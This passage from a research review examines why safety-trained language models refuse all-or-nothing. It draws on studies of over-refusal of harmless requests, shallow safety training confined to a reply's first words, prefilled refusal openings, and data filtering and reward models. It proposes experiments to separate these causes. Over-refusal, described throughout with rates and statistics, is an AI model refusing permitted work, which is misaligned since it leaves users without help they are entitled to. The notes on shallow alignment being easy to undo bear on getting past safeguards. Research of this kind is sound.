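The formula also predicts individual cases poorly. The condition $A > |R|$ held for 70% to 84% of the harmless look-alikes, depending on the model and the stage of training, so the formula predicts the pull for most of them. But when the researchers took an actual step on the harmful examples, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes in the margin was only 0.24 to 0.37. A first-order formula should be almost exact for a small enough step, so either the steps were too large or the measurements were noisy.

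As a control, the researchers removed ten random directions from the gradients instead of the ten main directions of the harmful examples. The share of harmless requests the model answered was then 2 to 6 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is odd because the gradients have one dimension for every trainable parameter, so ten random directions contain almost none of a gradient, and removing them should have changed almost nothing. Some of the differences between methods may therefore have causes other than the one the paper proposes.

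All three main models had also been through their developers' safety training before the experiment. The fine-tuning reduced over-refusal that was already there, so the study can't show what originally caused it. Chen and colleagues say their analysis doesn't show that harmful gradients are the only cause.

The preference margin compares only two replies, a helpful answer and a refusal, and the results again count refusals. The same formula could compare a refusal with a partial answer. A partial answer that states what it leaves out shares some wording with refusals, so training on harmful examples might also raise its probability, and more than it raises the probability of a full answer. Whether partial help would become more common depends on how much more the probability of a refusal rises. Researchers could measure this by calculating the gradients for the refusal, the partial answer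 and the full answer on a set of mixed requests.

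## Safety training that changes only the first words

The fourth explanation, shallow safety training, is that safety training changes how a model begins its replies to sensitive requests but changes little after that, so a reply that begins as a refusal stays one. This explanation concerns the reply itself, whereas researchers mostly measure the refusal direction before a model has written anything.

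A language model writes its reply one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each position $t$ it gives every possible next word a probability, based on the request $x$ and the words already written, $y_{<t}$. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each word the model generates becomes part of the text it continues. An apology at the start therefore affects every later word, even if training did not change how the model continues an apology.

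To locate the effect of safety training, researchers give a safety-trained model and its base model the same request and the same partial reply, then compare their predictions for the next word. The usual measure is the per-position KL divergence,

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{safe}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_{safe}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{base}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next words. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

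Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of opening with an apology and the trained model has a 95% chance. If every other opening is counted as a single option, the divergence between the models at the first position is about 2.0. A few words into the apology, the base model has a 90% chance of continuing it and the trained model has a 95% chance. The divergence there is only about 0.02, because both models continue an apology in much the same way.

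### Where trained and base models differ

In 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. The researchers took 330 harmful requests, had another model write a harmful answer to each, and measured how much the chat models' predictions diverged from the base models' over the course of each answer. The divergence was much larger over the first few words than later. Safety training confined to the opening is also easier to undo.

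The chat models would rarely write such answers themselves, so the measurement shows that once a harmful answer has begun, a chat model predicts the next words much as its base model does. The researchers didn't measure the divergence along partial answers, which would be more informative about all-or-nothing refusal.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from a divergence of about 1.8 per word at the start of a reply to about 0.5 further on. At those rates, the first five words contribute 9 to the total divergence and the next hundred contribute 50. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that safety training changes only the first words of this model's replies, although the change per word is largest there.

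### How an opening could settle the rest

Even without safety training, base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested this by supplying the first words of the reply and letting the base model write the rest. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge found the reply harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
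|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused, and base models learn this pattern in training. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it more likely to open with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and Gemma's chat model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

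Longer openings led to fewer harmful replies. About one reply in seven was harmful after a bare apology, compared with only one or two in a hundred after an apology that also stated a refusal. The judge checked only for harm, so the other replies could include safe partial answers as well as complete refusals.

If the opening determines the rest of a reply this strongly, the model will give all-or-nothing replies even when it is unsure whether to refuse. Suppose it opens by refusing in 60% of its replies to the question about keyless cars and by agreeing in the other 40%. If 98% of each group continue as they began, ending in a full refusal or a full answer, only 2% of all replies will mix refusal and help.

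The 2% share of mixed replies doesn't depend on how often the model refuses. It would be the same whether the chance of a refusal opening were 10% or 90%. Shallow training could therefore explain why partial help is rare even if the model has no sharp refusal threshold.

The example assumes that every reply opens with either refusal or agreement. A good partial answer to the car question can instead start by explaining that thieves relay the key's signal and that a blocking pouch prevents this. It can leave out the equipment and say so at the end. Shallow training can explain why such replies are rare only if it also explains why the model seldom begins this way.

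### Why later words might learn less

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on every word of an example refusal, but its effect is concentrated at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) attributes this to how predictable the later words are. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", a base model already assigns high probability to most of what follows, so training on those words changes it little.

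A model computes a raw score for each possible next word, then converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the correct next word a probability $p$, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes up that word's score with a strength of $1-p$. An unexpected opening word with a probability of 5% therefore gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01.

Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency, meaning a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. In their formal definition, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next word in the reply a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety training data.

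Their first proposition concerns how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in its parameters $\theta$. For every position after $t_c$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta \, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the raw scores. If one word already has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores hardly alters the probabilities. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is $0.14C$.

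The second proposition applies this to training. In both SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the positions up to $t_c$ supply most of the gradient when training starts. Lyu and colleagues prove that this holds over many training steps if the steps are small and the relevant gradients stay within fixed limits. Predictions at later positions therefore stay close to the base model's.

The proof assumes that a model is nearly certain of each next word after the first few, but real replies don't show this. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next word. For both kinds of reply, the average rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and don't claim to have verified the strict one.

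At a probability of 0.5, the limit in the first proposition is $C$. This rules nothing out, because converting scores to probabilities never passes on more than half of $C$. The SFT signal has the same problem. Five opening words with a probability of 5% each have a combined strength of 4.75. A hundred later words would add only 1 at 99% each, but 50 at 50% each. These sums ignore that the signals may partly cancel, and an average of 0.5 probably mixes many near-certain words with a few surprising ones. The measurements support the idea that later words are easier to predict, but the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands.

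Another condition of the theorem limits how far all the training steps together can move the parameters. If later predictions may change by at most 0.01, the paper's constants imply that the probability of any opening word can change by at most about 7 percentage points, unless openings respond more strongly to the parameters than later words do. Real safety training changes openings far more than that. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the start of the reply, so they explain why later words might stay the same but don't prove that the opening can change without the later words changing too.

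### A rival account

Bach and colleagues argue that later words receive weaker training signals simply because they come later. In their account, a late word depends on a longer chain of earlier words, which dilutes its signal. Early words also influence every prediction after them, so they receive signals from many parts of the training objective. Bach and colleagues apply this argument to supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

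This reasoning is less convincing for current language models than it first sounds. These models use the same parameters at every position and can draw directly on any earlier word, so the training signal from a late word doesn't have to travel back through all the words before it.

As evidence of unfinished training, the researchers counted "base-favored tokens", words or fragments that the base model rates as more likely than the trained model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 of these at the first positions and 35 after fifteen or more words. The corresponding counts in harmless contexts were 30 and 25. The most frequent were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, so many of the differences between the models have no obvious connection to safety.

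Bach and colleagues read a high count at the start as a sign of competition between the base model's habits and safety training, and a high count later as a sign of too little training. Because the measure is high in both cases, it can't be used to tell them apart. They also compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of the earlier Llama 3, so some differences may come from the change of release.

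The two accounts predict different results for a training reply that explains car theft in general terms for 80 words and then declines to describe the equipment. The unexpected refusal at word 81 should produce a strong signal if the signal depends on predictability, but a weak one if it depends on position.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* offers some support for predictability. The researchers trained a model on replies that start to comply with a harmful request and then turn to a refusal, which increased the divergence from the base model at later positions. Ordinary safety data contains few such replies because people don't naturally write replies like this. The result shows that training can change later words if the data includes a turn to refusal at that point. It doesn't refute Bach and colleagues, because a weak signal can still have an effect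 if training repeats it often enough.

### How often replies change course

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how replies open and where they decline, though its purpose was to develop a way to keep a model's refusals stable when its word choice is made more random. The researchers gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. About half the prompts called for a refusal and half for an answer. For the main set of replies, each model always took its most probable next word, and a panel of three guard models judged 8,512 of these replies to be refusals.

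Most refusals began with a phrase from a list of known refusal openings. Two Claude models labelled the 766 refusals that the paper's methods had missed at least once, recording how each reply opened, where it first declined and whether it gave any requested content before declining. The table covers the 715 refusals that the main method missed.

| How the refusal opened | Number |
|---|---|
| Deflection, such as sympathy or a disclaimer | 263 |
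| Objection to the request or its premise | 188 |
| Explicit refusal in unlisted wording | 181 |
| Agreement, followed by an explicit refusal | 31 |
| Agreement, with no explicit refusal later | 29 |
| Not classified, because the opening varied between runs | 23 |

Only 31 of the 8,512 refusals (0.36%) began by agreeing and then declined. In 29 of those, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, often right after offering to help. The other two gave part of the answer first. Thirty of the 31 came from Llama 3.1 and the two smaller Gemma models, so the pattern seems to be specific to particular models.

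The annotators also graded how much of the request each reply met (none, an alternative, part or all), but Howard and colleagues don't use these grades in their analysis. Their published results therefore show how often content came before a refusal, but not how often partial help came after one.

Other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of how often a reply that opens like a refusal turns out not to be one. About 7,800 of the refusals began with a listed phrase. The paper also reports what share of non-refusals its method left alone because they didn't begin that way, which implies that about 94 of roughly 10,000 did. So of some 7,900 replies that began with a listed phrase, the panel judged about 1.2% not to be refusals, which is close to the 2% in the example above.

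The true figure may be higher. Three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and their majority label matched the panel's on 45. In the other five, the panel called the reply a refusal and the majority did not, so some of the 8,512 were probably helpful replies. Replies were also cut off at 128 words or word fragments, so any later change of course was missed.

A partial answer would be the best reply to few of these prompts, so we would expect mixed replies to be rare even if the first words of a reply had no effect on what the model wrote next.

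### What happens when the opening changes

If the opening of a reply prevents partial help, a model that begins differently should give it more often. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal statement to the end of the training replies, models answered more harmless prompts, but the study didn't measure partial help. The replies in *FalseReject* and OpenAI's safe-completion examples open differently and contain partial help, but their content changed too, so we can't tell whether the opening made the difference.

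Howard and colleagues' results suggest that an accommodating start isn't enough to prevent a refusal. In a recurring pattern, a Gemma model offers to help, adds that the result must follow safety guidelines, and then says it can't write what the user asked for, without providing any content.

The same paper also shows what happens when a model's wording drifts away from its stock phrases. The researchers took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B normally refuses and sampled ten replies to each at different temperatures, with these results:

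| Reply | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent reply that doesn't refuse | 4.3% | 6.2% |

The share of replies with stock openings fell by 25 percentage points, but the share that didn't refuse rose by only two. If the stock phrase caused the refusals, using it less often should have produced far more answers. Instead, the model declined in other ways, such as advising against the request. This fits the finding, which Howard and colleagues confirmed in all seven models, that a refusal can usually be predicted from the model's activations before it writes the first word.

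A defender of the shallow-training explanation could reply that "I would advise against" is also a refusal opening and commits the model just as firmly. That is fair, but it changes the claim. The refusal would then be largely determined before the opening, and the opening would put that refusal into words and keep the reply from changing course.

### Why the model opens with a refusal

Shallow training can at most explain why a reply continues as it began, not why a model opens with a refusal when a borderline request has a harmless part. The reply to the owner who asks about keyless cars could open with a refusal or an answer, and the model would tend to continue either one. Something else has to make the refusal more likely, such as a binary policy, a reward model that ranks refusal first, or training data in which risky words appear only in refused requests.

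The finding that safety training changes only the first words does not point to one stage of training as the cause of all-or-nothing refusal. The proofs by Lyu and colleagues cover SFT and DPO but not RL with a reward model. For RL, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues informally that the reward model scores only replies the language model writes. Once the language model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a reply that begins to help, so training has little chance to correct how such a reply continues. The same applies to partial answers when the language model rarely writes them.

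Filtering could also make safety training shallower. Some partial replies answer for several sentences and then stop short of the risky detail, so an important choice comes late in the text. If a consensus filter removes these replies, the remaining examples are full answers and flat refusals, which differ from each other within the first few words. Training on those examples does little to teach a model any decision except how to begin.

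## Experiments that could separate the causes

Filtering, reward scores and shallow training are hard to tell apart because one decision about data can affect several stages of training. Suppose a developer removes contested examples before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then builds the reward model's training data from the same pool. The reward model isn't trained on those cases either, so it may score partial help badly. If it does, filtering and reward pressure would look like separate causes, even though the filtering also caused the bad scores.

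### How one dataset reaches several stages

Models with public training data show how many prompts the training stages can share. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes one such model family, from the Allen Institute for AI. All 10,983 of its prompts from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply answer, went into both the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and the pool for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Two other safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, each supplied 50,000 prompts for SFT and 26,356 for the DPO pool.

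*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later model family from the institute, for which most of the preference prompts came from the SFT data. A filtering step that removes chat examples tagged as unsafe discarded 48% of a new batch of about 75,000 user conversations. Prompts removed there are unlikely to return in preference training.

For part of the preference data, the developers also collected four replies to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 rate them, and kept only the best and the worst, because strong contrasts improved benchmark scores. A partial answer rated second or third would never enter training, even if every rater agreed on its rating.

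Filtering and reward modelling also overlap in reward-model projects. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) turned WildGuardMix into preference pairs by preferring refusals for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones, with no category for partial help. It then used an early version of its reward model to help select which pairs to keep. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses two reward models to select which pairs to keep and which to flip, so the scores of existing reward models determine what the next one learns.

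Researchers can't check for this overlap in most commercial models because, as *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) points out, instruction-tuning and reward-model datasets are still mostly proprietary.

### Four changes in every combination

A factorial experiment makes several changes in every combination, so that researchers can calculate the effect of each one separately. This one would start from a single base model and make four changes:

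| What changes | Version 1 | Version 2 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested examples in the SFT data | Kept | Dropped | SFT |
| Place of the refusal statement | First | Late | SFT |
| Contested examples in the reward model's data | Kept | Dropped | RL |
| Score for partial help | Raised | Lowered | RL |

The changes to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produce four models. Researchers test these, train each one with reinforcement learning (RL) under each of four reward settings, and then test the 16 resulting models. By contrast, the two models in OpenAI's matched pair differed in their examples, reward and perhaps policy all at once.

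The models being compared have to share the same base model because earlier training can affect the outcome. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied identical SFT and DPO to models that differed only in the last part of pretraining. It found a small gap in capability afterwards that was attributable to pretraining.

Contested examples would be those on which raters disagreed, including partial answers. The experimenters should replace each one they drop with a clear example, keeping the ratio of refusals to answers constant. Otherwise a change in that ratio could explain the result. It could also explain what López-Ávila and colleagues found when they restored dropped requests. Training an extra SFT model on the contested requests, with full answers in place of partial ones, would show whether the requests or the form of the replies matters.

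The experimenters can change the score for partial help by adding a fixed bonus or penalty whenever a judge identifies a reply as partial help. Before adding it, they should have both reward models score the same refusals and partial answers, which requires no RL. If the model trained without contested pairs scores partial help lower than the other does, filtering produced at least some of the reward pressure.

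The written policy must allow partial help in all 16 models. Testing the policy's effect would take two more models, with raters and judges applying a binary policy for one of them.

Changing only the labels can measurably affect refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained a model on the same 443 preference pairs with labels from two different methods. Refusal rates on harmless requests differed by 5.11 percentage points (95% interval 4.69 to 5.53).

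### Why repairing one dataset may not be enough

The formula for ideal RL training predicts how the two filters combine. Dividing its result for partial help by its result for refusal and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_{part}}{\pi^*_{none}} = \log\frac{\pi^{ref}_{part}}{\pi^{ref}_{none}} + \frac{r_{part}-r_{none}}{\beta}.$$

SFT sets the first term on the right and the reward model sets the second. Suppose a model gives one partial answer for every two refusals after SFT on complete data, but one for every eight after SFT on filtered data. Suppose also that a reward model trained on complete data scores partial help and refusal equally, that one trained on filtered data scores partial help 0.2 lower than refusal, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows partial help as a share of partial help and refusals combined.

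| SFT data | Complete reward data | Filtered reward data |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 33% | 6.3% |
| Filtered | 11% | 1.7% |

Repairing filtered SFT data raises partial help by less than five points if the reward data stays filtered, but by 22 points if the reward data is complete. In both cases, the repair quadruples the ratio of partial answers to refusals.

The analysis should therefore compare these ratios as well as percentages. If the ratios don't multiply as predicted, one possible reason is that partial answers were too rare after SFT for RL to sample and reinforce.

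### Measuring partial help and the refusal threshold

The main outcome is how often a model gives partial help on mixed requests, which have both a harmless and a risky part. A panel should agree beforehand that partial help is the best reply to each request.

The second outcome is how abruptly refusals begin as requests become more harmful. If raters give each request a harm score $h$, researchers can fit the curve

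$$R(h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(h-h_0))},$$

where $R$ is the probability of a complete refusal, $h_0$ is the harm score at which the model refuses half the time, and $k$ is the slope parameter. The refusal rate climbs from 10% to 90% over a distance of $4.4/k$. On a scale from 0 to 10, that takes 4.4 points if $k=1$ and about 0.9 if $k=5$.

Pooling topics can make a sharp threshold look gradual. If the thresholds for different topics vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the pooled slope is roughly

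$$k_{pooled} \approx \frac{k}{\sqrt{1+(k\sigma/1.7)^2}}.$$

With $k=5$ and $\sigma=1$, the pooled curve has a slope of only about 1.6. Researchers should therefore write a series of increasingly harmful requests on each topic and let $h_0$ differ between topics. Noise in the harm scores also flattens the curve.

Three levels of harm are too few to show whether refusals increase suddenly or gradually. *RefusalBench: Generative Evaluation of Selective Refusal in Grounded Language Models* (2025), a different benchmark from the protein-design one of the same name, tested when models decline questions that the supplied text doesn't properly support. Refusals rose by an average of 47 percentage points when the problems in the questions or text went from low to medium intensity. With no levels between those two, the increase could have been either sudden or gradual.

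The curve fit can also fail because a model refuses too little. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested requests of increasing severity on an Olmo 3 model, whose refusal rates at successive steps were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%. Since the refusal rate never reached 50%, $h_0$ lies beyond the tested range and any estimate of $k$ would be close to a guess. A pilot test should confirm that refusals go from rare to common across the tested requests before the main experiment.

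### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Partial help after SFT | Partial help after RL | Slope $k$ after SFT | Slope $k$ after RL | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Rarer if SFT data lacks contested examples | Rarest if both datasets lack them | Steeper if SFT data lacks them | Steepest if both datasets lack them | Dropping contested examples changes neither outcome |
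| Reward scores | Still common | Rarer if its score is lowered, more common if raised | No effect yet | Steeper if the score is lowered | Raising or lowering the score makes no difference, or partial help is already rare after SFT |
| Shallow safety training | Rarer if the refusal statement comes first | Difference remains | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Moving the statement changes the refusal rate but not partial help |
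| Refusal direction | Rarer in models where one direction has more control | Same pattern | Steeper in those models | Same pattern | Partial help varies widely between models with equally strong directions |

Reward scores can't affect a model before RL, so that prediction follows from the experiment's design. The prediction that filtering steepens the curve is less certain. A model trained on both answers and refusals to contested requests should learn to refuse them some of the time, but if those examples are filtered out, its behaviour on such requests depends on how it generalises from the clear cases.

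Shallow training doesn't imply a clear prediction about $k$ because it can make partial help rare whether or not the refusal threshold is sharp. Moving the refusal statement lowered over-refusal in Kim and Kim's SFT-only experiment, but it could have this effect simply by raising $h_0$.

The experimenters can't set the refusal direction in advance, so they would measure it in each finished model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) did this with 60 harmful prompts on released Olmo checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The direction had almost no effect in the base model, a clear effect after SFT and a larger one after DPO and RL. The directions measured from SFT onward were closely aligned. If the refusal direction explains sharp thresholds, $k$ should rise over the same stages.

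### How many prompts and training runs

The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To distinguish shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent prompts. For 10% and 15% partial help, this gives $7.85 \times 0.2175 / 0.0025$, or about 680.

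Replies to the same prompt resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a reply to a new prompt would. If the correlation between them is 0.5, five replies carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and each group would need about 410 prompts with five replies each, or 2,050 replies. Rewording one request 20 times also doesn't produce 20 independent prompts.

Testing on more prompts can't correct for differences between training runs. Suppose the share of partially helpful responses varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With one run per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the experiment could easily miss a true effect of five points.

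The factorial design reduces this problem because every comparison uses all the models. With three random seeds for each of the four SFT versions, six models are trained on contested examples and six aren't, which cuts the standard error to 1.7 points. That is just enough to detect a five-point effect, before counting the error from the choice of prompts. Training all 12 SFT models under each of the four reward settings requires 48 RL runs.

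Testing whether the two filters reinforce each other requires more data, because detecting a five-point difference between two effects takes about four times as much as detecting a single five-point effect. It is therefore practical to run the first experiment on a small model, then test a few of the most informative combinations on a larger one.

### Comparing released checkpoints

Another test requires no new training, because the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 developers released checkpoints from the SFT, DPO and RL stages. Researchers could give every checkpoint the same mixed requests and count the partial answers. The published results for each stage measure refusal or safety rather than partial answers.

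Tülu 3's average score on six safety tests fell with each training stage after SFT. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RL. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.4, 89.0 and 88.3.

The Olmo 3 report gives separate results for harmful and harmless requests. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test set, where both kinds of request are worded to look like attempts to get around safety training. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models reason before answering.

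| Model | Harmful refused: SFT | DPO | RL | Harmless answered: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Instruct 32B | 83.5% | 51.5% | 60.5% | 86.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Think 7B | 23.4% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Think 32B | 17.6% | 17.5% | 25.6% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In the Instruct models, over-refusal was highest after SFT, and preference training removed most of it. This fits the evidence that SFT alone can cause over-refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found a similar hint in Llama-3.1-8B, where the SFT version seemed more inclined to refuse than the final version.

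Refusing less is different from distinguishing requests better. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates the two with a standard measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ is the share of harmless ones refused, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds better, wherever its threshold lies. Applied to the table, the formula gives Instruct 7B a $d'$ of 2.05 after SFT, 2.40 after DPO and 2.55 after RL. Later training thus made this model both less inclined to refuse and better at choosing when to refuse.

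The change may come from the source of the preference data rather than from preference training itself. Qwen3-32B generated the preferred reply in many of the pairs, and it refuses only 25.7% of these harmful requests and answers 99.3% of the harmless ones. A model trained to prefer Qwen's replies would probably become more like Qwen.

The largest change came from extending Think 32B's RL stage from 750 steps to 2,300. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. That stage had no safety category among its prompts, although some chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, which includes safety requests. The report doesn't explain the rise, and knowing which stage produced it isn't enough to identify the cause.

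Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) audited 12 Olmo 3 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Instruct after SFT and 3.9% for the final Instruct model. Five other checkpoints were trained with RL directly from the base model. Their rates ranged from 10.3% after training on precise instruction following to 55.7% after general chat training, so RL without a safety goal can make a model more or less safe. Latif and colleagues warn that the branches differ in both data and objectives, which rules out a causal conclusion about reasoning training.

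Other details of how these models were trained also make it hard to infer causes. The Olmo 3 developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT model rather than the base model, and they chose checkpoints partly by informal "vibe tests". Tülu 3's RL stage rewards only answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to math problems. Neither family's RL stage used a reward model trained on safety preferences, so researchers can't use these checkpoints to test how such a model's scores affect partial help.

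Counting partial answers after each training stage would still be useful. If they are already rare after SFT, later rewards can't be what first made them rare in these models. If they are common after SFT but rare after DPO, the preference pairs are worth examining. Since the data is public, researchers could also count how many partial answers each filter removed.

### Measurement faults

A grader designed to detect harm can miss refusals entirely. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) graded the same Gemma model's replies to XSTest in two ways. A search for stock refusal phrases found 36.0% over-refusal, while Llama Guard 3, which checks for harmful content, found 0.0%. For a version trained with reasoning, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%. Reasoning therefore appears to sharply reduce over-refusal when measured by the phrase search, but barely change it when measured by Llama Guard 3.

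Even an accurate refusal label doesn't show what the reply contains. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* notes that a reply labelled as a refusal can still contain unsafe material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal, then separately scores how far a reply legitimises harm and how far it enables harm. A test of partial help also needs a score for useful content, because a flat refusal gets zero on both scales.

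The grader should also be independent of the training data. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced both the WildGuardMix dataset and a classifier trained on it. Olmo 3's training data included safety prompts from WildGuardMix, and the classifier graded the refusals in the table above, so a gap in the dataset could affect both the model and its score.

Ordinary grading errors increase the number of prompts needed. Suppose a grader recognises 80% of partial answers and wrongly labels 5% of other replies as partial. True shares of 10% and 15% then appear as 12.5% and 16.25%, and the experiment needs about 1,370 prompts per group instead of 680. If the grader makes more errors when the refusal statement comes first, the groups can appear to differ when they don't.

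Vague replies are a particular danger because the reward model might score them highly. Zheng and colleagues counted such replies as partial compliance. In the biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, "partial" covered everything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection to a harmless topic. An RL stage that rewards such replies could raise the measured share of partial compliance without producing any partial help.

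A checklist written in advance for each request would prevent this. For the question about keyless cars, the permissible items could be a general explanation of relay theft, the signal-blocking pouch and the steering lock. The restricted items would be the equipment and procedure for carrying out the theft. A reply would count as partial help only if it covered at least one permissible item concretely and no restricted ones. The grader could record separately whether the reply includes a statement that something was left out.

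Tests of commercial systems have another source of error, because a filter can block a request before the model replies, and the block can be mistaken for a refusal by the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an input classifier blocked 794 of 7,664 test prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself wrote 790 refusals. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the apparent over-refusal. Experiments can avoid this error by running open models without external filters. Tests of commercial models should report blocked requests separately.

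Unfinished replies can look like refusals too. In one test, Latif and colleagues obtained a final answer from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on only 63.8% of the prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%. An experiment that compares models before and after RL should report missing answers separately, since RL can change how long a model reasons and therefore how often it reaches its output limit before answering.
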